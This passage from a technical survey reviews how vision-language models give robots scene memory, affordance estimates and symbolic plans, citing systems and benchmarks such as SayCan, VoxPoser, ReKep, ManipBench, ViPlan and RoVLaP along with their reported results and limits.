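A companion paper, *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), breaks down the gain from the repaired graphs by question type. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points on questions about the route, such as which object came into view first, but by only 0.2 points on questions about what was in which room. Even the repaired graphs had fewer than half of the object types in the right room, partly because the software assigned objects seen through a doorway to the room the agent was standing in.

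They also tested whether the model uses its memory by giving it the memory of a different walk. Swapping a written memory changed 203 of 800 answers. In a model that received the same facts both as text and through a separate graph encoder, swapping only the encoded graph changed 12 answers. About as many changed when the same test was run twice, so supplying a map doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it.

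### Updating the map

A correct graph becomes wrong when someone moves the mug or opens the dishwasher. SayPlan assumes that objects stay where they were when the graph was built. Gu and colleagues showed in simulation that ConceptGraphs can remove an object that the robot no longer sees in its expected place and add new ones. In a real laboratory, their robot went to fetch a shirt with a NASA logo and found it missing, so GPT-4 suggested looking in the laundry bag, a sensible guess made without a record of where the shirt went.

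A more recent system, DAAAM, keeps such a record. Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025), in *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, built it to maintain a graph while the robot moves:

1. It segments the images and tracks each region from frame to frame, ten times a second. For an object that moves in view, it reconstructs the path.
2. For each short period, it finds the smallest number of frames that together show every object, and allows one extra. It picks frames in which the objects are large and central, and a captioning model describes the objects in a batch.
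3. It merges sightings that have similar geometry and features. Instead of overwriting the old description, it adds the new one to the object's history with the time of the sighting.
4. A language model searches these histories to answer questions about what the robot saw, where and when.

The dishwasher's node could thus hold one description with the door closed and a later one with it open. On the researchers' extended set of questions about long robot recordings, DAAAM improved accuracy by 53.6% over the strongest competing method and reduced position errors by 21.9%. Every method received the camera's true position, which removes one source of duplicates. DAAAM still had trouble with questions about small objects. *R4DSG* (2026) applies a similar idea to day-long video from a wearable camera, keeping each object's identity and recording when its place or state changes.

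Changes that happen while the robot is elsewhere are harder to handle. According to Rotondi and colleagues, methods for detecting these changes are sensitive to their settings and to image resolution. Most graphs also store a single version of the scene, so they can't represent that a mug is probably still on the table but may have been moved.

### Explicit maps and video memory

The alternative to a stored map is to keep the video and have a long-context model answer questions from it. But with an explicit map, an engineer can inspect and correct the entries, and software can calculate distances from the stored positions. A map can also hold facts that the current image doesn't show. Rotondi and colleagues give the example of a metal bottle that looks the same full or empty. If the map records that the bottle is full, the robot can prepare for the extra weight.

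The drawback of a stored map is that the system decides what to store before it knows the question. *LVMem* (Khoruzhaya, Kalmykov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a horse sculpture that a robot had passed. DAAAM had a node for the sculpture, but the node's description covered the reflective surface and a gradient from dark to light, not the actual colour, which was still in the recorded image.

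The few direct comparisons disagree. *SuperMap* (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash either a written scene graph or the original video. The graph led to better answers about which fire extinguisher stood near a cone and a plant, and about where a bag had been earlier. But these are two illustrative examples with an older model, so they don't show how often a graph helps.

Pandey and colleagues ran a larger comparison on VSI-Bench-Debiased, with 16 frames per video and Qwen3-VL-8B:

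| What the model received | All questions | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Frames and graph | 44.0% | 35.3% |
| Frames and another scene's graph | 43.8% | 37.3% |
| Graph only | 28.6% | 12.1% |

Adding the right graph lowered the score by about as much as adding the wrong one, so the extra text may have distracted the model regardless of its content. The low counting score is also consistent with the graphs' design, since they don't track individual objects. The result is evidence against this kind of graph, but not necessarily against maps with 3D positions and stable identities. Sixteen frames are also a weak test of long video memory.

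LVMem stores a written description of each ten-second stretch of video, together with the time, the robot's position and a link to one of the frames. A vision-language model searches the descriptions and can open the linked images when it needs more detail. In a test of 210 questions about long recordings, LVMem matched or beat the graph-based DAAAM on yes-or-no questions. DAAAM with GPT-5-Mini was still the most accurate on free-form answers and on questions about time, but it did much worse with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Retrieving more images improved some of LVMem's descriptions but made some of its position estimates worse.

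## Working out which actions an object allows

A stored map can record that the mug is on the table and the dishwasher is closed. Before acting, a robot must also determine what it can do with them and how, for example whether it can lift the mug from where it stands and which part of the dishwasher door to pull. The usual method comes from SayCan, which estimates whether a whole action will succeed. Later systems also work out where on the object to act.

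### SayCan

If someone asks a language model for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the room doesn't contain one or the robot can't use it. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by limiting the model to skills that the robot had already learned and estimating whether each would work. In their system, SayCan, each skill has a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and its score is

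score = P(useful | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | present state)

The language model provides the first factor. It doesn't write a plan freely. Instead, the system reads off the probability that the model assigns to each skill's description as the next step. The second factor comes from a value function, which estimates the total reward a robot can expect if it tries a skill in the present state. Ahn and colleagues set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure, so

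expected reward = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

The value is therefore a learned estimate of an affordance for this robot at this moment. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill makes no progress towards the goal.

Suppose the instruction is to put the mug in the dishwasher, and the robot is facing the dishwasher with the mug on a table behind it. The scores might be:

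| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Put the mug in the rack | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the mug", but the robot can't see the mug, so the product is higher for "find the mug". Once the robot has found it, the system adds that step to the plan and scores every skill again. This time "pick up the mug" has a high chance of success. The process ends when "done" gets the highest score. The language model never receives the camera image, so only the value function can account for the mug being out of view.

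Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. A one-armed mobile robot handled 15 kinds of object in an office kitchen and in the mock-up of that kitchen where it had learned its skills. A plan or its execution counted as successful if two of three human raters approved it.

| Setting | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
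| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Mock kitchen, without the value function | 67% | – |

SayCan produced 17 fewer correct plans without the value function. On 11 instructions that tested whether the system took the current state into account, such as "put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding the can, it planned seven correctly with the value function and two without it. On 15 instructions that spelled out the task, such as moving the rice chips to the far counter, the value function made no difference.

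The language model caused 65% of the errors and the value function 35%. The model often ended long plans too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack other than an apple, although asking it to write an explanation first helped.

SayCan's main limit is its fixed list of skills. To add a skill, an engineer has to supply a way to perform it, an estimate of its success and an example for the prompt. One network, which takes the skill's description as input, produces all the estimates, but it still needs training on attempts at the skills. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test instructions correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. The system also can't easily recover when a skill fails despite a high estimate.

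The success estimate isn't quite an affordance in Gibson's sense, because it depends on what the robot has learned as well as on its body. If the robot has never learned to lift a mug by the handle, "pick up the mug" may get a low score even though the gripper fits the handle.

*Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later system that does not compute these estimates in advance. A VLM plans subtasks for a robot model. The VLM's prompt describes the kinds of command the robot model can follow, but the system has to learn from the robot's attempts when each one is feasible.

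### VoxPoser

A success estimate for "open the dishwasher" doesn't specify where to pull or what to avoid on the way. SayCan leaves these details to the learned skill. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, instead had a language model express them as values in the space around the robot. VoxPoser takes an instruction and colour images with depth, and outputs a path for the gripper:

1. GPT-4 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as grasping the handle and pulling it.
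2. For each subtask, GPT-4 writes a program that calls an object detector to find the relevant objects and parts.
3. The program fills a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells with values. An affordance map marks where the gripper should go, and an avoidance map marks what it should keep away from. Further maps set its speed, its rotation, and whether it is open or closed.
4. A motion planner searches for a path with low cost. The robot takes the first step, and the planner then computes a new path from the latest images, five times a second.

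The cost of a cell p is

cost(p) = −[2A(p) + B(p)]

where A comes from the affordance map and B from the avoidance map. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, with B at 0 beside a glass and 1 well away from it. A cell next to the glass with A = 0.8 costs −1.6. A cell slightly farther from the handle, with A = 0.7 but clear of the glass, costs −2.4, so the planner takes the detour. GPT-4 writes the program once per subtask, which is why the system can replan quickly even though the language model is slow.

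Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on five real-world tasks, including closing a drawer and opening a bottle, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 88% of attempts, and in 70% when the researchers interfered, for instance by pulling the drawer open again. A comparison system, in which a language model chose the settings for predefined movements, succeeded in 24% of attempts without interference and 0% with it. VoxPoser also used a predefined pushing motion for tasks where the map guided an object instead of the gripper.

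Most of the errors on the real robot came from perception, and the detector was less reliable for parts than for whole objects. VoxPoser also had difficulty with tasks that depended on the details of contact. In simulation it opened a door in 6.7% of attempts and a fridge in 18.3%. But when a robot used VoxPoser's paths as a starting point, it could learn how the door and the fridge respond with less than three minutes of practice, which raised the rates to 88.3% and 91.7%.

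### ReKep

A value map can draw the gripper towards a mug, but it isn't a natural way to specify that the mug must stay upright. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, a team that included most of VoxPoser's creators, used relations between points instead. ReKep takes the same inputs as VoxPoser:

1. A segmentation model outlines everything in the image. Software groups the features within each outline into five clusters and proposes the centre of each as a keypoint, a point with a known 3D position.
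2. GPT-4o receives the image with the keypoints numbered. It divides the task into stages and writes constraints for each stage as short programs.
3. A solver finds gripper positions and angles that satisfy the constraints, and updates them about ten times a second as a tracker follows the keypoints.

Each constraint is a function f of the keypoints that counts as satisfied when f ≤ 0. Some constraints apply at the end of a stage, such as having a teapot's spout above the cup. Others apply throughout it, such as keeping the teapot level while the robot carries it. For a mug with one keypoint at the base and another on the rim directly above it, a constraint to keep it upright could be

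f = 0.95 − h / d

where h is how much higher the rim point is than the base point, and d is the distance between them. The ratio h/d is the cosine of the tilt, so this allows a tilt of about 18°. If the rim point is 9 cm above the base point and 2 cm to one side, then d is 9.2 cm and f is −0.03, which satisfies the constraint. At 8 cm above and 5 cm to the side, f is 0.10 and the mug is tilted too far. GPT-4o only has to choose the points and the relation, since the program does the arithmetic.

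The researchers ran ten trials on each of seven tasks, including pouring tea, folding clothes and packing shoes. They also repeated three tasks while moving the objects:

| Condition | VoxPoser | ReKep, automatic | ReKep, constraints from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, undisturbed | 10.0% | 44.3% | 68.6% |
| Three tasks, disturbed | 6.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% |

VoxPoser fell from 88% on its own five tasks to 10% on these tasks, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the list of tasks. ReKep's success rate was 24 points lower when it chose keypoints and constraints automatically. Typical errors were a missing keypoint or a constraint that used the wrong one. The tracker caused the most failures, because it lost track of keypoints when something blocked the camera's view.

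Small objects may be especially difficult. ReKep discards a keypoint if it lies within 8 cm of another, so an ordinary mug could lose the point on its handle or its rim, and GPT-4o can't choose a part without a keypoint.

Newer systems learn to predict such locations. *VLAff* (2026), for example, was trained on 204,000 episodes from first-person videos of people handling objects. Given an image and an instruction, it outputs a grasp, a path and a heatmap of where to touch. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) builds a similar division into a robot policy, separately predicting which object to act on, where and how.

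### ManipBench

These systems depend on a model choosing the right place to act. *ManipBench* (Zhao, Raval and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 VLMs on this choice alone, using 12,617 multiple-choice questions. Most questions show an image with numbered points, and many also include a grid. The model has to choose where a robot should make contact, let go or push.

Questions based on real robot recordings came in two formats. In one, the model picked a complete movement, with a contact point and start and end squares, from four options. In the other, it first picked the contact point and then, given the correct one, the end square. An answer in the two-step format counted only if both choices were right. These were the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall in May 2025:

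| Recordings | Complete movement: Gemini / people | Two steps: Gemini / people |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 91.6% / 88.0% | 40.3% / 82.5% |
| DROID, doors, drawers and similar | 90.9% / 99.0% | 36.2% / 94.0% |
| DROID, pick and place | 86.9% / 98.0% | 45.3% / 63.5% |

Part of the drop comes from combining two steps, since a model that gets each one right 65% of the time gets both right only 42% of the time. A complete movement may also be easier to recognise, because the model can check whether the start and end fit together. A robot in a kitchen has neither advantage, because it isn't given four options, one of which is correct.

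Average accuracy across all 33 models was 52.5% for pick-and-place tasks, 39.6% for articulated objects (those with moving parts, such as drawers) and 35.7% for dynamic tasks such as shooting a ball at a target. Many of the models are small and score near chance, so these averages are well below the best results.

Models that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to perform better on a real robot. Zhao and colleagues had eight of the models choose action points for a robot arm in 21 trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 18 trials and GLM-4V-9B, the weakest, in two. Across the eight models, the correlation between robot success and benchmark accuracy was 0.89.

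Without options to choose from, models also struggle to list the actions an object allows. *PAC Bench* (2025) tested models on the affordances of 115 kinds of object and gave credit for naming at least one correctly. Llama 4 Scout, one of the better models, averaged 40.9%, and models were much worse at naming all of an object's affordances.

### Choosing the part to act on

A model can give a wrong answer about a drawer because it hasn't learned that drawers open by pulling, or because it based its answer on a different part. Sattigeri (September 2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*. The test used computer-generated images of 19 articulated objects, such as a camera, a safe and a refrigerator. Eight VLMs had to choose which of five actions a robot should apply. In one version of the prompt the model chose the part to act on, and in another the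 prompt named it.

The right action was "pull" for ten objects, "push" for eight and "lift" for one. A constant baseline that always answers "pull" therefore gets 10 of 19 right, a score of 0.526. The models' results, as correct answers out of 19, were:

| Model | Model chooses the part | Prompt names the part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 16 |
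| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 13 |
| Always "pull" | 10 | 10 |

The models scored 0.158 to 0.474 when they chose the part themselves, all below the baseline, and 0.684 to 0.947 when the prompt named it. The difference was most striking for buttons. When the models chose the part, they said "push" in only one of 64 answers about objects with a button to push. When the prompt named the button, seven of the eight models said "push" for all eight objects, and the eighth did so for seven.

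When asked about a camera, the models explained how to pick it up. This was marked wrong because the expected answer was about the button. Sattigeri concludes that the main difficulty is finding the part of an object that an action must be applied to (part grounding), rather than knowing the actions themselves.

However, the prompt gave no goal. Picking up a camera is a sensible action for a robot, and the button is the right answer only if the goal is something like taking a photograph. The models may therefore have scored low because they answered for a different task than the test's designer intended, not because they couldn't find the button.

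Sattigeri also asked the models to mark a location on each object, and the results give some independent evidence of poor localisation. On the same 19 images, every model's points were on average farther from the correct location than the centre of the image was. On 28 photographs of real tools, only Claude Fable 5, Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 clearly beat the centre point. The usual measure, the share of points within a set distance of the target, did not reveal this. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on it for the photographs, but always answering with the centre scored 93%, because the tools were in the middle of the picture.

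### What naming the part gives away

If part grounding is the bottleneck, a detector that finds the part should fix the problem. But naming a part does more than identify it, because the word "button" already suggests pushing. Sattigeri (2026), in *GroundBench*, therefore supplied the part's name and its location separately. The follow-up used the same 19 objects and three OpenAI models, and also repeated the prompts without the image. These are the correct answers out of 19, with the image and then without it where the paper gives both:

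| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the image | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Object's name | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Object's name and part's region | 5 / 5 | 5 / 9 | 10 / 11 |
| Object's name and part's name | 14 / 11 | 13 / 12 | 13 / 17 |
| Object's name, part's name and region | 16 / 9 | 13 / 12 | 17 / 17 |
| All of these, plus how the part moves | 13 / 11 | 10 / 10 | 15 / 17 |
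| Always "pull" | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the models had the image, they scored above the baseline only when the prompt named the part. Giving them the region without the name wasn't enough, although they almost always placed their own point inside it. Without the image, GPT-5 got 11 right from the object's name and the region, one more than the baseline. In this set, the part's name determined the action, because every hinged door needed pulling and every button needed pushing. When Sattigeri removed the image from the prompts that named the part, GPT-5 did better in two of the three cases and no worse in the third.

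GPT-5 could therefore have got its high scores by matching words to actions. Such matching is still a kind of action knowledge, so it fits the first study's claim that the models can choose the right action for a button, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can infer how a part moves from its appearance. It also changes the practical advice, because a detector may need to label the handle as well as outline it. Given the label, a short lookup table could choose the action without a VLM.

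GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this account as well. Given the part's name and region, it gave 16 correct answers with the image and 9 without it, so the image may have contributed something. The model also often ignored the required answer format, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Both studies are too small to rank models or give reliable rates. With the part named, GPT-5 answered 18 of the 19 correctly in the first study but only 13 in the second, a difference larger than most of the gaps between models. The second study offered eleven actions instead of five, worded its prompts differently, and ran each prompt only once. Twelve of the 19 regions were approximate, which may have made the region-only condition harder. The best-supported finding is the large improvement from naming the part, since it appeared in all eight models.

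GroundBench also tested whether a model changes its answer when the prompt names a different part of the same object. On 74 of these questions, covering 32 objects, GPT-5 gave the action for the newly named part 86% of the time. It failed all nine questions where the right action changed from "push" to "lift", but it hardly ever answered "lift" anywhere in the study. Sattigeri didn't repeat these questions without the image, so GPT-5 may again have relied on the words alone.

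Neither study tests the most useful condition for robotics, in which the prompt states a goal without naming the part. Sattigeri suggests prompts such as "turn the camera on" as a later extension. These would require a model to work out from the goal that it needs a button, find the button in the image, and choose to push it.

### Robots with non-human bodies

The models' knowledge of actions comes largely from descriptions and pictures of people, whose hands can do things that many robots can't. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tests whether VLMs adjust when a prompt describes a different body. It uses six hypothetical versions of a cylindrical robot, 30 cm wide and 50 cm tall, each with one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The scooping robot, for example,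 can handle only objects under 1 kg and no wider than 30 cm. For comparison, the study also describes a humanoid robot with a person's capabilities.

Jones and colleagues tested the latest models as of September 2025. The models received images of 100 kinds of object, 86 of them in scenes made with a video generator, and had to list what a given robot could do with each. The researchers compared the answers with human labels using F1, which penalises both missed and invented affordances. For the humanoid, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.36. Gemini did best on the other robots, with an average of 0.50.

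For the humanoid, the models often suggested reasonable human actions that weren't among the three being scored, such as throwing a tennis ball, and left out pushing. They identified pushing much more often for the robot whose description mentioned a pushing mechanism. This suggests that describing the body helps, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because that robot's description names the action the model has to give, while the humanoid's description names none.

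The models did worse on specific limits, which were a better test of whether they took the robot's body into account. The lifting robot could lift only things it could get underneath, but Claude and GPT-5 listed objects on the ground. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the robot could lift only one kind of object in the dataset. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models also suggested a screwdriver and a paint pot.

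Apart from these two abilities, the models more often missed a possible action than suggested an impossible one. Missing a possible action is safer, but it leaves a robot idle when it could have helped. Adding a short description of the task improved the scores by 0.03 to 0.1 in a preliminary test on the real images, which is consistent with the ambiguity in Sattigeri's prompts.

Another way to account for a robot's body is to learn from what the robot manages to do, as SayCan did. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found, in experiments with several robots, that a particular robot can't always use the parts of objects that people mark as usable. Its method therefore combines human labels with the results of the robot's own attempts. The method also worked on kinds of objects absent from the training data.

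*VAMOS* (2025) applies a similar idea to navigation. A VLM proposes routes, and a learned affordance function scores them for the robot that will follow them. It rates stairs as passable for the legged robot Spot but not for the wheeled robot Hound. The function also helped when there was only one robot, because it rejected routes that the VLM had drawn through obstacles.

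## Planning over the perceived state of a scene

A robot that has found the mug, the dishwasher and the door handle still has to act in the right order. Classical planning programs are good at finding that order, but they need a list of facts about the scene instead of an image, and a rule for how each action changes those facts. Many read both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998.

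### An action in PDDL

A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file contains the rules, which are the available predicates and actions. The problem file describes one particular scene, with its objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. In the domain file, putting a mug in a dishwasher could look like this:

```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?m - mug ?d - dishwasher)
  :precondition (and (holding ?m) (open ?d))
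  :effect (and (in ?m ?d) (gripper-empty)
               (not (holding ?m))))
```

The planner replaces ?m and ?d with particular objects, such as mug_1. If s is the set of predicates that are true now, and s contains all the preconditions, the next state is

s′ = (s − removed) ∪ added

Here the action removes "holding" and adds "in" and "gripper-empty". Everything else stays as it was.

Suppose the domain also has the actions "open-door", which requires an empty gripper, and "pick-up", which requires an empty gripper and a mug on the table. The problem file lists two facts, that the mug is on the table and that the gripper is empty. It doesn't mention the door, and planners usually treat any unlisted fact as false (the closed-world assumption). The planner therefore treats the dishwasher as closed and finds a three-step plan, which is to open the door, pick up the mug and put it in.

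Suppose a VLM misreads the image and reports that the dishwasher is open. The shortest plan becomes "pick up the mug, put it in". This plan is valid because every precondition holds in the state the planner received and the final state meets the goal. But the real dishwasher is closed, so the robot carries the mug into the door. With its gripper full, it has to put the mug down before it can open the door.

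Leaving out a true fact can instead make the planner report that a solvable task has no solution. For example, no action is possible if the file omits the fact that the gripper is empty. *UniPlan* (2026), a system that combines a VLM with PDDL for mobile robots, failed in about 16% of cases. The most common cause, at 7.5% of all cases, was that the VLM recognised the objects but got their states wrong, for example by omitting a necessary predicate.

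*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that failing to detect a book is not evidence that there is no book. But under the closed-world assumption, a planner treats an undetected book as absent unless the system adds a way to represent "unknown".

### Translating a description for a planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model only as a translator. A person writes the domain file and one worked example. GPT-4 then turns a written description of a new task into a problem file, the classical planner Fast Downward solves it, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

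The researchers compared this with GPT-4 writing the plan itself, on 20 problems in each of seven domains. These are the shares of problems with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Restacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
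| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4's own plans mostly failed because they did not account for preconditions. In the cocktail tasks, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. With the planner, most failures came from errors in the problem file, such as missing connections between floor tiles. Without the worked example, the combined system solved nothing. In one such attempt, GPT-4 made up a predicate and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. These results are for GPT-4 as of September 2023, so the middle column does not show how well current models plan.

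Liu and colleagues also had a home robot move a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner found a route with a cost of 22. GPT-4 alone took the bottle to the pantry first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The user's description gave the location of every object and the distances between places, so the robot didn't have to work out the initial state from its camera.

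### Judging predicates from images

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written description with images. It turns each predicate into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a VLM answers it from the current image. The planner Fast Downward uses the answers to make a plan. The VLM then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects afterwards. If an answer doesn't match what the action's definition predicts, the system reads the whole state again and makes a new plan.

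The alternative was direct planning, in which the VLM received the image, the goal and a list of actions and chose what to do. The researchers tested both arrangements with five open models on 75 block-stacking tasks and 75 tasks in a simulated household. The results were almost opposite:

| Arrangement | Blocks | Household |
|---|---|---|
| VLM judges predicates, planner searches | 46% | 5% |
| VLM plans directly | 9% | 34% |

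The stronger models judged most of the block predicates almost perfectly. In the household tasks, even the strongest were less than 90% accurate on whether something was open, reachable or next to something else. A single task could require up to 120 such judgements, and one error could ruin the plan. If a model wrongly rejected a precondition, the planner often reached a dead end, and if the model wrongly accepted one, as in the dishwasher example, the robot kept attempting an impossible action.

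The 34% for direct planning is weak evidence that VLMs plan well from what they see. When Merler and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-38B a blank image, its success with blocks fell from 16% to 4%, but its household score stayed at 24%. The model seems to have relied on general knowledge of household tasks and on text describing objects outside the camera's view. The simulator gave the planner-based system equivalent information, which a real robot wouldn't have.

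Asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently help. On household tasks, it lowered the success rate of models that wrote full plans from 39% to 23%. Like the open models, GPT-5.2 did better with a planner on block tasks and without one on household tasks.

*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) has the VLM fill in a form that accepts only defined predicates and objects of the right type. This prevents made-up predicates, but the VLM can still enter a false statement, such as "the dishwasher is open" when it is closed. The system needs no written rules for actions, because a simulator generates the possible next states and a search favours those that meet more of the goal. In April 2026, Azirar and colleagues reported the best results so far on ViPlan, but their system read the household states from text, so that part of the result doesn't test vision.

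### Planning for more than one possible state

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show the VLM's confidence. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a robot with a radio behind its gripper. The VLM's answer is that the robot is holding the book it was asked to move, so the robot goes to the shelf without it.

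Their system, RoVLaP, reads the probabilities that the VLM assigns to the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't provide enough evidence. If "null" is the most likely answer, the system sets p to 0.5. Otherwise it calculates

p = P(true) / [P(true) + P(false)]

and updates its belief with each new image:

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the robot starts with no idea whether the dishwasher is open, and two images give p = 0.7 and p = 0.6. The odds become 1 × 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, which is a probability of 78%. The system keeps states in order of likelihood until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it has to keep both "open" and "closed" and find a plan that works for either. If pulling on an open door does no harm, that plan is to open the door first, then pick up the mug and put it in. The robot may waste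 one action, but it won't arrive at a closed door while holding the mug.

On ViPlan's household tasks, RoVLaP succeeded more often than the same approach with yes-or-no answers. Its protection against perception errors depends on the VLM being unsure when it is wrong. The update also counts every image as new evidence, so three views of a closed door with the same misleading reflection, each giving a 0.7 probability that the door is open, would raise the belief that it is open to 93%. The system would then discard the possibility that the door is closed.

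### Planning directly from images

Direct planning does not need predicates. *Look Before You Leap* (Hu, Lin et al., 2023) introduced an early version called ViLa. In ViLa, GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, receives an image, the instruction and the steps completed so far, and writes a plan. The robot carries out only the first step, and GPT-4V then writes a new plan from a new image.

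On eight tabletop tasks with ten variations each, ViLa succeeded 80% of the time and SayCan 13%. When asked to bring an empty plate, ViLa first removed the apple and banana from it, while SayCan tried to pick up the plate with the fruit still on it. SayCan's detector had recognised all three objects, but the language model had no information about how they were arranged.

The comparison favoured ViLa somewhat, because SayCan ran on Llama 2, a weaker language model. This difference probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because in a related simulation GPT-4 without images did no better than Llama 2, and ViLa did far better than both.

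Much of ViLa's success came from looking at the scene again after each step. On four other tasks, in which objects moved or actions failed, it succeeded in 90% of attempts when it received new images and in 17.5% when it had to follow its original plan.

A current system of this kind is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released on 30 July 2026. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how a developer connects it to a robot's navigation software or to a vision-language-action model. ER 2 processes live video, selects the next step and calls a tool to carry it out. It can plan ahead while the robot is still moving.

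### Choosing the action and its location

A plan in words can be too vague to carry out. In an example from Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench* announcement, a robot has to put four napkins on a couch. Qwen3-VL-4B planned to grasp the "napkin on the table" four times, and a separate pointing model, Embodied-R1, chose the same napkin each time. GPT-5.2 wrote more specific phrases, such as "top-left napkin", but Embodied-R1 still couldn't tell the napkins apart.

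*Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose both the right actions and the right locations for them. It has 1,009 tasks in 308 real scenes, and the only actions are grasp, place, open and close. For each grasp, the model must draw a box around the object, and the overlap between this box and the correct one must be at least half of the total area they cover. For each placement, it must mark a point inside the correct region. A task counts as a success only if every action and location is right, although the order can vary where it doesn't matter.

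The researchers compared models that chose actions and locations together with pairs of models that divided the work. These are the success rates for detailed instructions:

| Who plans and who locates | 1–4 actions | 5–8 actions | 9–26 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash does both | 67.2% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 plans, Embodied-R1 locates | 41.8% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 does both | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
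| Qwen3-VL-4B plans, Embodied-R1 locates | 37.3% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B does both | 39.5% | 18.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B does both, after extra training | 58.2% | 33.8% | 21.7% |

Microsoft's conclusion that joint planning works better holds for the Qwen models, but GPT-5.2 did much better with a separate pointing model. Joint planning seems to help only if the model can locate objects well itself, and GPT-5.2 had scored poorly on the pointing test PixMo-Points. Vague instructions such as "tidy up the table" were harder for every model. On the longest tasks, they reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 42.7% to 17.9%.

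The extra training data came from recordings of robots at work. Software split each video wherever the gripper closed and reopened, a VLM identified the object involved, and the segmentation model SAM 3 tracked it to find where the robot had picked it up and put it down. This produced about 43,000 plans with locations. On a real robot, the same training raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-VL-32B from 10% to 70%, but the test covered only ten tasks. The recordings and the benchmark come from different parts of the same dataset, DROID, so some of the improvement on the benchmark may reflect familiarity with that kind of scene.

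### Learning the predicates

A planner cannot take a dishwasher door into account if nobody has written a predicate for whether it is open. In *VisualPredicator*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had a robot learn its predicates by trial and error in simulation.

Each predicate is a short Python program that can query a VLM. The one for "holding", for example, first checks the gripper's sensors. If the fingers are open, it returns "false". Otherwise it crops the image to the gripper and the object and asks the VLM whether the robot is holding the object. The VLM also receives the previous image and action, which helps when the robot's arm blocks the view. Other predicates are computed from existing ones, such as whether a block rests on a plate, either directly or on top of other blocks.

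The robot learns in a loop:

1. It tries to solve practice tasks with the predicates and action rules it has, and records which actions succeed and fail.
2. A VLM compares these cases and proposes new predicates. If "put-in" failed with the dishwasher closed and worked with it open, "the door is open" would be a good candidate.
3. A search keeps a small set of predicates that best predicts when each action will succeed.
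4. The system works out new preconditions and effects for each action and tries again.

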